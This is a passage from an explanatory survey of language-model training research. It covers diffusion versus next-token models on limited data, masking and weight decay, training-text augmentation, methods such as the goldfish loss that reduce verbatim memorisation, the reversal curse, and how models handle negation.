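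Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that repeated text is nearly as good as new text for about four passes in a next-token model and about 100 in a diffusion model. But the compute a diffusion model needs to match a next-token model grows as the amount of text to the power of 2.174, so doubling the text multiplies that compute by about 4.5. The advantage therefore matters only to developers with little text and plenty of compute.

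Ni and colleagues found the same reversal with more text. After 480 passes over a billion tokens, their diffusion model scored 56% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending for a passage, where guessing gets 25%. The next-token model scored 41%. They estimate that diffusion models need over 100 times as much training compute to reach their full potential. They also found that diffusion models overfit if the dataset is small enough and the training long enough.

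A model can still improve at some tasks while its loss on new text is rising. Some of Ni and colleagues' next-token models kept improving on multiple-choice tests after their loss started rising. They had become overconfident, so their loss on correct answers went up, but their loss on wrong answers went up more, and they picked the correct answer more often. Test scores are a useful check on the loss for this reason. In Prabhudesai and colleagues' comparison on 100 million tokens, the best diffusion model beat the best next-token model on eight of nine tests.

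### Is masking the reason?

Unlike next-token prediction, masked diffusion hides part of the input, uses words on both sides of a gap, and predicts words in any order. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, isolated the effect of hiding words by masking the input of an ordinary next-token model. For the cat sentence, such a model sees "The old ___ slept on the ___" and must still predict every next word from what is to its left, such as "slept" from "The old ___".

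The models had 0.6 billion parameters and were trained for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. Some next-token models used more ordinary regularisation instead of masking. One had a weight decay of 0.5 instead of the usual 0.1. Another used dropout, which set a random tenth of the internal values in certain layers to zero at each training step.

| Training method | Average accuracy on six tests |
|---|---|
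| Next-token | 46.83% |
| Next-token with masked input | 47.98% |
| Masked diffusion | 48.08% |
| Next-token with weight decay of 0.5 | 49.95% |
| Next-token with dropout of 0.1 | 51.30% |

Masking the input was enough to bring the next-token model almost level with diffusion, and Gao and colleagues conclude that masking is the main source of diffusion's advantage. That may be right, but the last two rows make masking look like a weak remedy. It gained 1.2 points, while weight decay and dropout, which don't hide any words, gained 3.1 and 4.5.

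Other researchers got less from masking the input of next-token models. Ni and colleagues found that hiding 10% of the tokens helped but left the model well short of diffusion, and that heavy masking ruined it. In Prabhudesai and colleagues' tests, masking did not improve the loss, but training a next-token model on the same texts in several shuffled orders did, and with 16 orders it came close to diffusion. The results may differ partly because Gao and colleagues drew a new masking share for each text, which left some texts almost whole, whereas the other two teams seem to have used a fixed share throughout each run.

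In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler explanation for most of the gap: the next-token models in earlier comparisons had too little weight decay. They trained both kinds of model on 100 million tokens, first with the usual weight decay of 0.1 and then with the much larger values, 0.8 or 1.6, that worked best for next-token prediction.

| Loss on new text, by model size | 140 million | 257 million | 664 million |
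|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token, usual weight decay | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Masked diffusion, usual weight decay | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Masked diffusion, strong weight decay | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |
| Next-token, strong weight decay | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Next-token, strong weight decay, masked copies added | 3.47 | 3.40 | 3.33 |

Diffusion models clearly beat next-token models at every size with the usual weight decay. Strong weight decay removes this large advantage and puts the next-token models slightly ahead. Xu and colleagues treat the two as level in that case, which seems fair because a diffusion model's reported loss is only an upper limit on its true loss, and they did not tune the weight decay separately for diffusion.

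The last row shows what masking adds once weight decay is strong. Here the model trains on each text twice, whole and with blanks, and the loss is

next-token loss on x + 0.4 × next-token loss on x̃

with up to half of the tokens hidden in x̃. This lowered the loss at every size and from every random starting point that Xu and colleagues tried. The average gain was only about 0.006 for their smallest model, with 72 million parameters, and 0.03 for the largest, with 1.4 billion. They estimate that this is worth about 1.3 times as much text, although the estimate involves extrapolating to infinitely large models. It also makes each training step more expensive.

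So masking does seem to do something that weight decay doesn't, and Xu and colleagues have a theory to explain it. If a rare surname appears in only one training passage, it identifies that passage, so the model can learn to look up the next word from the surname alone, which doesn't help with any other text. If masking sometimes hides the surname, the model has to learn from clues that also appear elsewhere. Xu and colleagues' mathematical version of this argument is a small case of the original proposal, with the rare surname as the misleading surface pattern.

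Their largest models behave somewhat as the theory predicts. The biggest gains from masking came mostly at ordinary tokens, such as "and" or a comma, that followed an unusual context, such as a rare name, a change of alphabet or broken web text. But while masking improved the loss by at least 1 on 6.6% of tokens, it worsened it by at least 1 on 5.4%. Masking's largest accuracy gain, from 45.1% to 55.3% on a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ, is less impressive than it looks because guessing would get 50%. No other accuracy score changed by more than 2.2 points.

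### Wrong words, reversed text and filled-in middles

Hiding words is one way to corrupt training text. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. They trained a next-token model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens of web text, about a fortieth of the amount usually recommended for a model of that size.

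Random replacement puts a random word where the blank would be, as in "The old piano slept on the warm mat", and the model must still predict the original words. Reversed training presents some texts from last word to first. Researchers also study training in both directions as a remedy for the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" fails to infer "B is A". Another method has the model predict a word up to five places ahead, although about 64% of the time the target is still the next word.

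Fill-in-the-middle cuts a text in two places and moves the middle to the end. The model reads "The old", then "on the warm mat", and then produces "cat slept", with special markers showing where each piece belongs. Developers use this method mainly to train coding assistants, which often have to insert code into an existing file.

| Change to training | Lowest loss on new text | Reached on pass |
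|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Fill-in-the-middle, half of texts | 3.947 | 16 |
| 15% of tokens masked | 3.910 | 28 |
| Half of texts reversed | 3.910 | 32 |
| Predicting up to five words ahead | 3.870 | 60 |
| 15% of tokens replaced at random | 3.841 | 28 |
| 5% replaced, half reversed, up to five ahead | 3.805 | 68 |

Random replacement did better than masking at the same rate. Chen and colleagues suggest that a blank shows where a word is missing, whereas with a wrong word the model must use context to work out which words are reliable. They also point out that masking trains the model on a blank symbol that never appears when the model is in use.

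Combining methods could also make results worse. Random replacement at 15% and predicting further ahead each worked well, but together they reached only 3.995, barely better than no change. Predicting several words ahead depends on the nearby words, which the replacements had corrupted. Lowering the replacement rate to 5% and adding reversed texts produced the best result in the table.

Fill-in-the-middle's lowest loss is 0.068 below the baseline's, which is about two-thirds of the gain from masking. But it doesn't delay overfitting. The loss reached its lowest point on pass 16, as the baseline's did, then climbed steeply and was worse than the baseline's by pass 40. Chen and colleagues were looking for ways to keep a long training run useful, so they write that fill-in-the-middle provides essentially no benefit. That is too strong, because a developer who stopped at pass 16 would still have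 a better model than the baseline.

A bigger doubt is that the baseline was probably under-regularised. Chen and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.033, whereas Xu and colleagues got the best results with 0.8 for a model of nearly the same size on a similar amount of text. The learning rates also differed, so the two settings are not directly comparable. Masking lowered the baseline's loss by 0.105, but adding masked copies lowered the loss by 0.003 for Xu and colleagues' model with 140 million parameters, which already had strong weight decay. Much of the table's improvement from altered text might therefore disappear with better-tuned weight decay, although nobody has tested that for random replacement or reversed text at these settings.

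### Hidden patches in pictures

Image researchers use masking in two main ways. Cut-out, the method mentioned earlier, greys out a square of each training picture. Terrance DeVries and Graham Taylor introduced it in 2017. The square sometimes covers a cat's face, so a network that recognises cats only by their faces then has to use the ears, legs or tail. In their experiments, cut-out reduced a large network's error on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures from about 3.9% to 3.1%.

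The benefit of cut-out did not extend to other kinds of damage. In the 2019 experiments that introduced AugMix, the mixture of overlaid alterations described earlier, a network trained with cut-out got about 27% of corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures wrong, the same as a network trained without it. AugMix reduced the figure to about 11%. This fits the earlier finding that training on altered pictures helps mainly with similar alterations. A picture with a covered square resembles one where an object is partly hidden behind another, but noise and blur affect the whole picture.

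The masked autoencoder, which Kaiming He and colleagues introduced in 2021, is closer to BERT. A program divides a picture into 196 square patches and hides 147 of them, or 75%. One part of the network, the encoder, processes only the 49 visible patches. A smaller part, the decoder, then predicts the pixels of the hidden ones. If vᵢ holds the true pixel values of patch i and v̂ᵢ the predicted ones, the loss is

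(1/|M|) Σ_{i in M} ‖ v̂ᵢ − vᵢ ‖²

As in BERT, the model is scored only on its predictions for the hidden parts. Developers have to hide far more of a picture than of a sentence because neighbouring patches look similar. If they hid only a few patches, the model could fill them in by extending the surrounding colours and lines, without learning anything about the objects in the picture. After this stage, developers discard the decoder and fine-tune the encoder on labelled pictures.

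Random masking of images can replace much of the other augmentation. Kaiming He and colleagues found that leaving out random crops and mirror images during the masked stage of training lowered final accuracy by only about one point. They explain that each picture gets a new mask on every pass, which already makes it a new training example.

The evidence on robustness is harder to interpret. Their largest network beat the best earlier system on the corrupted pictures of ImageNet-C, but their smallest did worse than that system. Network size clearly mattered a great deal, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking. A fair test would take two networks of the same size, put only one through the masked stage, and then fine-tune both in the same way.

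The concern with image generators, as with language models, is that they will copy their training data. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) mentions earlier work that prevented generators from memorising by removing many patches from each picture before training. A generator cannot reproduce patches that its developers removed beforehand, whereas a masked autoencoder that gets a new mask on every pass eventually trains on every patch of a picture.

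### Copying after many repetitions

Fill-in-the-middle is a good test of whether random variation prevents recitation, because the cuts fall in different places each time a text appears. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained two 3-billion-parameter models on the same set of about 103 billion tokens, which included excerpts from old books that appeared between 1 and 128 times. One model was trained on all the text from left to right. For the other, half of the web text and all the book excerpts were rearranged.

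The researchers then gave each model 100 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would reproduce the next 32 exactly. They counted a passage as extractable if that probability was at least 0.1%. The left-to-right model had 3,279 extractable passages and the fill-in-the-middle model had 2,230, about a third fewer. But among excerpts that had appeared 128 times, more were extractable from the fill-in-the-middle model. For shorter continuations, it overtook the left-to-right model after fewer repetitions. Rearranging the text slowed memorisation but did not prevent it, as one would expect, since every version contains the same words.

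Masked diffusion models seem to copy less of their training text than next-token models. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave both kinds the beginnings of training passages that continued with personal details, such as email addresses. The diffusion models revealed substantially fewer of these details.

How much a diffusion model copies also depends on how many steps it takes to fill in the missing words. Suppose two words are missing from a memorised passage and the model has a 50% chance of getting each one right. If it fills in both at once, it gets both right 25% of the time. If it fills in one first, and seeing that word raises its chance on the other to 90%, it gets both right 45% of the time. Luo and colleagues prove that, if the order of filling in is fixed, using smaller steps never lowers the chance of an exact copy. The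 proof assumes that extra correct context never makes the model's predictions worse. Some of the protection may therefore come from how people run these models rather than how they train them.

Training on less data also conflicts with avoiding copying. Diffusion models get the most out of a small dataset by training on it hundreds of times, and repetition is one of the main causes of copying. Ni and colleagues warn that heavy reuse of data increases the risk of memorisation and recommend stricter privacy checks.

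### Skipping the same words every time

Hans and colleagues designed a training loss specifically to prevent recitation and named it the goldfish loss. The model reads the complete text, but the loss leaves out some of its predictions. Let Gᵢ be 0 for the tokens that the loss skips and 1 for the rest, and let |G| be the number of tokens it counts:

goldfish loss = − (1/|G|) Σᵢ Gᵢ log p( xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁ )

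If the loss skips "cat", the model never trains on predicting "cat" after "The old" in that passage, though "cat" is still in the input when the model predicts "slept". When the model later begins to reproduce the passage, it has to predict the skipped word from general patterns of language, and one wrong word usually makes the rest of the text differ from the original.

Skipping tokens in the loss protects long passages much better than short phrases, because the chance of an error compounds with each token. Suppose a model has memorised a text and predicts each token correctly with probability 0.999. It will reproduce 256 tokens perfectly 77.4% of the time. If the loss skips every third token and the model predicts those correctly 95% of the time, the rate falls to 1.06%. For 16 tokens, it falls only from 98.4% to 75.3%.

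The developer also has to decide which tokens to skip. If the program skipped a random quarter on each pass, the chance that it would skip a given word on all of the first five passes would be about 0.1%, so the model would soon have trained on nearly every word. Hans and colleagues therefore make the choice depend on the text. A formula turns the preceding 13 tokens into what looks like a random number, and the loss skips the next token if the number is low enough. Whenever the same passage appears, in whatever document, the loss skips the same words. (In their own comparison, the random version was only slightly worse at preventing copying, which is surprising given this argument.)

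To test the method under extreme conditions, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. The model could reproduce 84 of the articles word for word after ordinary training, but none when the loss skipped a quarter of the tokens. They also trained smaller models on 20 billion tokens of text in which 2,000 Wikipedia articles appeared 50 times each. When the loss skipped a quarter or a third of the tokens, these models copied the articles hardly more than a model that had never seen them. With a quarter skipped, 81% of attempted recitations first went wrong at a skipped token, which is good evidence that the method works for the intended reason.

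Ordinary regularisation does not seem to offer the same protection. Hans and colleagues cite earlier findings that weight decay and dropout are not enough to stop language models from memorising. This is the clearest case in which leaving words out does something that other regularisation doesn't, although the words are left out only of the loss and the model still reads them all.

Later tests mostly confirm the result. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested models on book excerpts that had appeared 128 times in training. It measured copying with Rouge-L, a score based on the longest run of words, not necessarily adjacent, that two texts share in the same order. A score of 1 means a perfect copy. An ordinary model with 8 billion parameters scored above 0.95 on most excerpts, while models trained with the goldfish loss stayed below 0.4, even though the loss skipped only 2% of the tokens.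 *Apertus* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, uses the same 2% setting and reports that copying still rises slightly in the 8-billion-parameter model at the highest repetition counts.

*Democratizing AI* (2025) applied the goldfish loss while further training existing models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. Copying fell to about the level for texts left out of the further training. It rose slightly in the largest model, probably because it had already memorised the skipped words during its original training, and the goldfish loss can't remove existing memorisation.

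Skipping tokens also makes the model learn less from each text. Hans and colleagues found that a model that skips a quarter of its tokens needs 26.7 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 20 billion. *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) confirms that skipping more tokens reduces copying further but worsens general prediction. It reports similar protection from a method that works on already trained models without special training.

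Near-copies of a text can weaken this protection. If two versions of a news article differ by one word, the formula gives different results for the next 13 tokens, so the loss may skip different words in each version. The model can then learn the whole passage from the two versions together. With the 50-token window that *Apertus* uses, one changed word affects the next 50 tokens.

The goldfish loss also doesn't hide which texts a model trained on. Hans and colleagues used a statistical test that wrongly flags only one unseen article in a thousand as training data. The test still identified 88.5% of the training articles when the loss skipped a quarter of the tokens, compared with 99.75% after ordinary training.

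The goldfish model apparently lost the exact wording of the articles it was trained on but kept much of their substance, which is relevant to the proposal that models should learn content. On a measure of similarity in meaning, its text scored 75% against the original articles, compared with 97% for an ordinary model and 5% for a model that had never seen them. But this measure compares whole passages, and a passage can score high while getting a name or a date wrong.

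## Does filling in blanks teach facts or only sentence patterns?

Someone who has learned that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can answer "Who was the first woman in space?" and can tell that "Tereshkova was not the first woman in space" is false. A model that has learned the fact, and not only the sentence, should also be able to recall the name from the description and change its answer when "not" is added.

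Ordinary language models do badly on the first test. Training with blanks helps a lot, though mostly because some of the blanks effectively train the model on the reverse question. Early models trained with blanks did poorly on the second test too, but improved when researchers also trained them on which answers were wrong.

### The reversal curse

A language model can learn "A is B" and still fail on questions that need "B is A". Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Reversal Curse* with invented people, so the models could not already know the answers. They fine-tuned GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each of 30 facts appeared in 30 wordings, always with the name first. Another 30 facts always had the description first.

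| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% right | 0.0% right |
| Description first | 96.7% right | 0.1% right |

(The 50% is lower partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly, and not just a name.)

When the model was trained on a fact with the name first and then asked for the name from the description, it gave the right name no more probability than a random one. Berglund and colleagues also tried other models, a larger dataset, and extra facts stated in both orders to show that facts can be reversed, but none of this helped. Each tested fact appeared in thirty wordings, all with the name and description in the same order.

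The models easily infer "B is A" when the prompt contains "A is B". They fail when they have to retrieve the fact from their weights, as with the question "Who taught Aristotle?" in *Latent learning*.

The same seems to be true of real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data, and its later training may discourage it from identifying private people.

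At least one recent model has the same problem. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-4B, a small model built for step-by-step reasoning, on facts in one order. The model correctly answered at least 81% of questions in that order and at most 3% in the opposite order. But the test limited answers to 32 tokens, which leaves hardly any room for reasoning. With more room, a model might list the people it knows about and check each one.

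The training loss largely explains the failure. Next-token prediction trains the model to produce "director" after "Daphne Barrington", but never "Daphne Barrington" after "director". People state well-known facts in both orders, so web text trains the model in both directions. But most facts are rare, so the problem remains even after training on trillions of tokens, as Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*.

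To help models answer reverse questions, Golovneva and colleagues train on every text twice, once normally and once backwards. The reversal keeps names and other chosen phrases intact, so "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" becomes "'A Journey Through Time' of director the is Daphne Barrington". They report far better results on these questions than ordinary training gives for the same compute.

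*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) provided another early clue. GLM, which was originally trained to fill in blanks, got about 80% on name-first facts where Llama, a next-token model, got 0%. The two models differ in other ways, so this only suggested that training on blanks was the reason.

### Restoring a blanked-out document

Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, used blanks to train an ordinary next-token model. A program replaces a randomly chosen share of a document's tokens, between 5% and 95%, with a blank symbol, and the blanks fall in different places on each pass. The prompt contains the blanked text and a request to restore the original, and the model trains on writing out the complete text. For the example above, the prompt could contain "Daphne ___ is the ___ of 'A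 ___ Through Time'", and the right answer would be the whole sentence.

Let s₁, …, s_T be the tokens of the prompt and answer together, and let mₜ be 1 for tokens in the answer and 0 for tokens in the prompt:

masked fine-tuning loss = − (1 / Σₜ mₜ) Σₜ mₜ log p( sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁ )

This is still next-token prediction, but a damaged copy of the sentence comes first, so the word "director" may already be in the context when the model has to produce "Daphne Barrington".

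Pan and colleagues tested the method on the fictional people invented by Berglund and colleagues and on 94 Wikipedia articles about events in 2025, which were mostly new to the models. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, except for the last row, which is for LLaDA, a masked diffusion model of the same size.

| Training method | Name-first facts, same order | Name-first facts, opposite order | Wikipedia, same order | Wikipedia, opposite order |
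|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.4% | 0.0% | 37.7% | 28.2% |
| Ordinary, with paraphrases | 91.0% | 0.4% | 68.5% | 39.6% |
| Reverse training | 63.7% | 12.5% | 60.9% | 42.5% |
| Masked fine-tuning | 65.8% | 94.9% | 98.0% | 93.0% |
| Masked diffusion (LLaDA) | 87.3% | 91.3% | 90.8% | 77.8% |

These scores are somewhat generous. They measure the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's answer, so half a name earns half a point. Pan and colleagues also reported each model's score from the point in training where it did best on the test questions. But neither choice could produce a gap as large as the one between 0.0% and 94.9%.

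The paraphrases in the second row kept the information in its original order. When Pan and colleagues also had a model reorder the information, Llama's score on reversed Wikipedia questions rose from 39.6% to 62.8%. This fits the training-loss explanation, because a reordered paraphrase sometimes puts the answer after the clue.

Two checks help show that masked fine-tuning works because the model has to supply missing words using the visible ones. When the researchers replaced the masked document in the prompt with random tokens, accuracy fell to the level of ordinary fine-tuning. When they left the document whole, the model learned nothing useful, because it could copy the answer from the prompt. The gain therefore doesn't come from the prompt format or from having varied text in front of the document.

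The method roughly doubles the compute for each training step, because the model processes two copies of the text. Pan and colleagues argue that faster learning makes up for this, but their own estimates point the other way. They fit each accuracy curve with

A (1 − e^(−kx))

where x is the number of steps, A is the final accuracy, and a larger k means faster learning. For same-order Wikipedia questions, k is 0.0032 for masked fine-tuning and 0.0069 for ordinary fine-tuning with paraphrases. Masked fine-tuning takes about twice as many steps to level off, although it does so at a much higher accuracy (93% against 63%), and nobody has to pay for paraphrases.

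Pan and colleagues also hid parts of worked solutions to mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Llama-3.2-3B got 73.5% right after masked training and 68.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. The gains in their three other comparisons were 1.3 points or less, so blanks seem to help much more with recalling facts than with learning procedures.

### The blank has to cover the right word

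Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied which blanks matter in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. They call the first thing in a fact the source and the second the target, so in their nonsense sentence "femp are more dangerous than glon", femp is the source and glon is the target. The reverse question gives glon and asks for femp.

They trained models on many facts in both orders, so that the models could learn how each relation reverses, and held back the reversed version of the test facts. They used four benchmarks:

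- **Symbols:** three-token facts built from 1,000 artificial entities and 20 relations.
- **Nonsense comparisons:** sentences like the one about femp and glon.
- **Celebrities:** Berglund and colleagues' invented people.
- **Categories:** a hierarchy of made-up groups, in which "gruds" are a type of "abmes".

Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction scored near 0% on the reverse questions. Models trained with either kind of blanks did better on all four benchmarks, and the paper gives exact figures for three of them.

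| Benchmark | BERT-style masked model | Next-token model with masked fine-tuning | Either method, source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The first two columns differ in more than training method. For the nonsense words and celebrities, the masked model was BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, and the next-token model was Google's Gemma-3, with 4 billion. The 45.0% is also far below the 90% or more that Pan and colleagues report for the same celebrities with four other models. Pan and colleagues gave partial credit for half-right names, which may explain some of the gap, but probably not all.

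In the last column, which is the important one, Coda-Forno and colleagues let the program hide anything except the source. Accuracy on reverse questions fell to zero. To answer such a question, the model must produce "femp" from "glon", and it is trained to do this only when "femp" is hidden. If "femp" is always visible, a model in masked fine-tuning can copy it from the prompt, as Pan and colleagues' models did when there were no blanks.

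So these models don't work out the reverse of a fact from its forward version. Filling in "___ are more dangerous than glon" already trains them to get from glon to femp, and random blanks provide this practice without anyone writing reversed sentences. This is useful, but the scores overstate the achievement.

The same limit applies in the forward direction. In another test, Coda-Forno and colleagues hid the source and the relation but never the target. The model saw the target in every training step and used it to predict the hidden words, yet scored 0% when it had to supply the target itself. The goldfish loss relies on this limit, since a model can read a skipped word many times without learning to produce it.

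The successful models had learned more than a link between two words, though. Coda-Forno and colleagues gave them "glon are more dangerous than ___", which keeps the relation but swaps the roles. A model that had only linked the two words would answer "femp", making the sentence false, but none of the models ever did. They had learned which sentences the pair belongs in, and the researchers accept that this could be called generalisation in terms of behaviour.

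### Does the model store one fact or two?

Coda-Forno and colleagues also recorded the models' internal activity at the point where a model supplies its answer, once for a fact and once for its reverse. The two patterns were far apart. Given the difference between two patterns, a simple classifier could not reliably tell whether they came from a fact and its reverse or from that fact and certain other facts. They conclude that the model stores the two directions as separate entries, with nothing that marks them as the same fact.

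This evidence is weaker than the result on hidden words. The recordings capture the model just as it is about to produce "glon" in one case and "femp" in the other, so the patterns would probably differ even if both answers drew on a shared record. Also, the classifier could find only linear relationships, as Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge.

Jeon and colleagues seem at first to have found the opposite. They prove, for a masked diffusion model with one layer, that training on a fact in forward order also improves the answer to the reverse question. Suppose the model sees "___ is B" and must fill in A. The visible word B supports the answer A by an amount

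α × Y(A, B)

Here Y(A, B) is a stored number for how strongly B suggests A, wherever the two words stand. The other factor, α, is the share of attention that goes from the blank to B, and it does depend on position. (Attention is the mechanism by which a language model draws information from other parts of the text.)

If p(A) is the probability that the model currently gives to the right answer, the loss changes with the stored number at the rate

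∂loss / ∂Y(A, B) ≤ − α (1 − p(A))

The right-hand side is always negative, so each training step raises Y(A, B). The reverse question, "B is ___", uses the same stored number with a different α. Next-token training on "A is B" raises Y(B, A) and leaves Y(A, B) unchanged.

For example, suppose there are 100 possible names, training has raised Y(A, B) to 12, and everything else contributes nothing. If the blank gives half its attention to B in the forward sentence, the support for A is 6 and its probability is 80%. If the blank gives only 30% of its attention to B in the reverse question, the support is 3.6 and the probability is 27%. After next-token training, the probability of A in the reverse question would still be 1%, the same as guessing.

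The argument works only if the model pays enough attention to B in the reverse question. Jeon and colleagues prove that attention scores in the two orders are positively correlated for RoPE, the usual way of encoding position in large language models, but only under statistical assumptions that real models may not meet. For a simpler scheme called ALiBi, the correlation is perfect. Older schemes mix a word's position into the stored information, so the theory predicts less benefit for them.

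They tested this with one-layer models that learned pairs of letters, such as d and D, always with the lowercase letter first. At a sequence length of 10, every model did well on queries in the trained order. On reversed queries, the next-token model got 0% right, while the masked model got 11.5% with the older position scheme, 43.1% with RoPE and 99.8% with ALiBi. The three masked versions differed only in position scheme, so their results are good evidence for the theory, at least in very small models.

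Large masked diffusion models also do fairly well on reversed questions after training on facts in one order. LLaDA correctly answered 44 to 48% of reversed questions about parents and children, and 81.5% of those from T-REx, a collection of facts from Wikidata. It did better on questions in the trained order, as in the worked example.

The two papers don't really conflict. Jeon and colleagues' proof assumes that A is the hidden word. If A is never hidden, nothing raises Y(A, B), and the theory predicts the failure that Coda-Forno and colleagues observed. The papers also compare different things. Coda-Forno and colleagues compare predicting B from A with predicting A from B, which correspond to two separate numbers in Jeon and colleagues' model, Y(B, A) and Y(A, B). Jeon and colleagues show that the link from B to A is shared whether the blank comes before or after B.

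A reasonable reading of both is that the model stores each fact as two one-way links, each of which works in more than one word order. Next-token training builds one of the links and random masking builds both. Jeon and colleagues leave open how a model learns that "parent of" is the reverse of "child of".

### Sentences that add no information

It is also possible to weaken the reversal curse without blanks or reversed text. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, add sentences that are true by definition. Their training data for one couple contain three statements:

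- The name of Alice's husband is Bob (six copies).
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

The reverse question asks for the name of Bob's wife. Ma and colleagues paired names at random to make 100 couples and fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion parameters. The model scored 0% on the reverse question when trained on the forward fact alone, and about 50% when the other statements were added.

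The theory covers a model with one layer. In a small example, the model has one number for each pair of a name it reads and a name it produces.

| | Reads "Alice" | Reads "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Produces "Alice" | 1 (true by definition) | x (reverse fact) |
| Produces "Bob" | 1 (forward fact) | 1 (true by definition) |

No training sentence fixes x. But among the solutions that fit the data, training tends to find the one with the smallest nuclear norm, which is a measure of a matrix's size that favours simple, repetitive ones. For x between 0 and 1, the norm of this table is

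√( (1 − x)² + 4 )

This is 2.24 when x is 0 and 2 when x is 1, so training pushes x towards 1 and the model learns the reverse fact. Without the two statements that are true by definition, the smallest solution is zero everywhere except in the forward cell, so x stays at 0.

The method is fragile in real models. Reverse accuracy reached nearly 100% when names were single-token numbers, but fell to 10% for three-token names. Lowering the weight decay from 0.30 to 0.15 cut reverse accuracy from 55% to 12%. The wording also matters. With the plainer statement "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned the reverse fact and often named Bob as Bob's own wife. It had learned to copy the name in the question, a shortcut that the added sentences encourage.

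Ma and colleagues' result still matters for the theory because a next-token model can apparently learn some of the reverse link without direct training on it. Their model is never trained to produce "Alice" with "Bob" in its context. It is trained to produce "Alice" in other sentences, which is consistent with Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that a model must be trained to produce the source. For practical use, masked fine-tuning looks much more reliable.

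### Birds can fly, and birds cannot fly

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether "not" changes how models fill in a blank. They inserted negations by hand into sentences from LAMA, a collection of fill-in-the-blank sentences about facts. BERT-large gave "fly" a probability of about 61% in "Birds can ___" and about 74% in "Birds cannot ___".

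The results are less extreme across the whole collection. On the largest group of facts, about 20,000 from T-REx, BERT-Large gave the same first answer to the original and negated versions 45% of the time. Two versions of ELMo, an older model, did so 79% and 89% of the time. BERT-Large's ranking of all possible words changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between the original and negated versions. As a check, Kassner and Schütze compared questions that differed only in the person named, such as where Einstein and Newton were born. Changing the person usually altered the ranking more than adding "not" did.

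Giving the same answer is not always a mistake. A language model predicts what people write, and people mostly deny things that someone might believe. For example, they write that some birds cannot fly because a reader might assume that all birds can. BERT also handled some negated sentences sensibly, completing "The capital of X is not ___" with words like "known" or "listed". However, it wrongly completed "A beagle is not a type of ___" with "dog", at a probability of about 82%.

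Irrelevant words also had a large effect. With "Talk?" in front of "Birds can ___", BERT-Large's answer changed from "fly" to "talk". In most groups of facts that it had answered correctly, a well-chosen distracting word made it answer wrongly more than half the time, and the effect often persisted with 20 neutral sentences between that word and the blank. Kassner and Schütze conclude that the models mostly choose words that often occur with the subject, such as "religious" with "Quran", which is close to learning sentence patterns.

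One possible cause is that negated sentences are rare in ordinary text. To test this, Kassner and Schütze trained BERT from scratch on an artificial language with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. The language had 200 subjects and ten pairs of opposites, such as good and bad, and subjects in the same group shared the same properties. The training data included every true sentence for 70% of the subjects. For the rest, it included only the positive or only the negative sentences, and the model had to infer the others. The model correctly completed about 90% of the sentences it was trained on but only 20% of the new ones, so balancing the data did not solve the problem.

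Kassner and Schütze then fine-tuned the same model to label sentences as true or false, and it got 100% of new sentences right. They conclude that BERT can learn negation if it is given labels. That seems right, although choosing between two labels is also much easier than choosing the right word from a whole vocabulary.

### Penalising the wrong word

Filling in blanks in ordinary text teaches a model what people wrote, but not which other words would have been false. Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, added that information by using negated sentences. (This is Arian Hosseini, not the Hosseini of the experiments on photographic negatives.) Their program analysed the grammar of sentences from Wikipedia and inserted a negation into each. A native speaker checked 100 of the results and judged 94 correct.

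Each training example consists of the original sentence followed by its negated version with a blank, such as "Humans have a rational soul. Humans do not have a rational ___." Given the first sentence, "soul" is now the wrong answer, and the loss penalises the probability p that the model gives to it:

penalty = − log( 1 − p(soul) )

The penalty is 1.20 if the model gives "soul" a probability of 70%, but only 0.11 at 10%. The original sentence has to be included because a negated sentence on its own may well be true. To stop the model from avoiding the word everywhere, half the examples repeat the original sentence without "not", and on these the loss penalises any departure from the model's earlier predictions.

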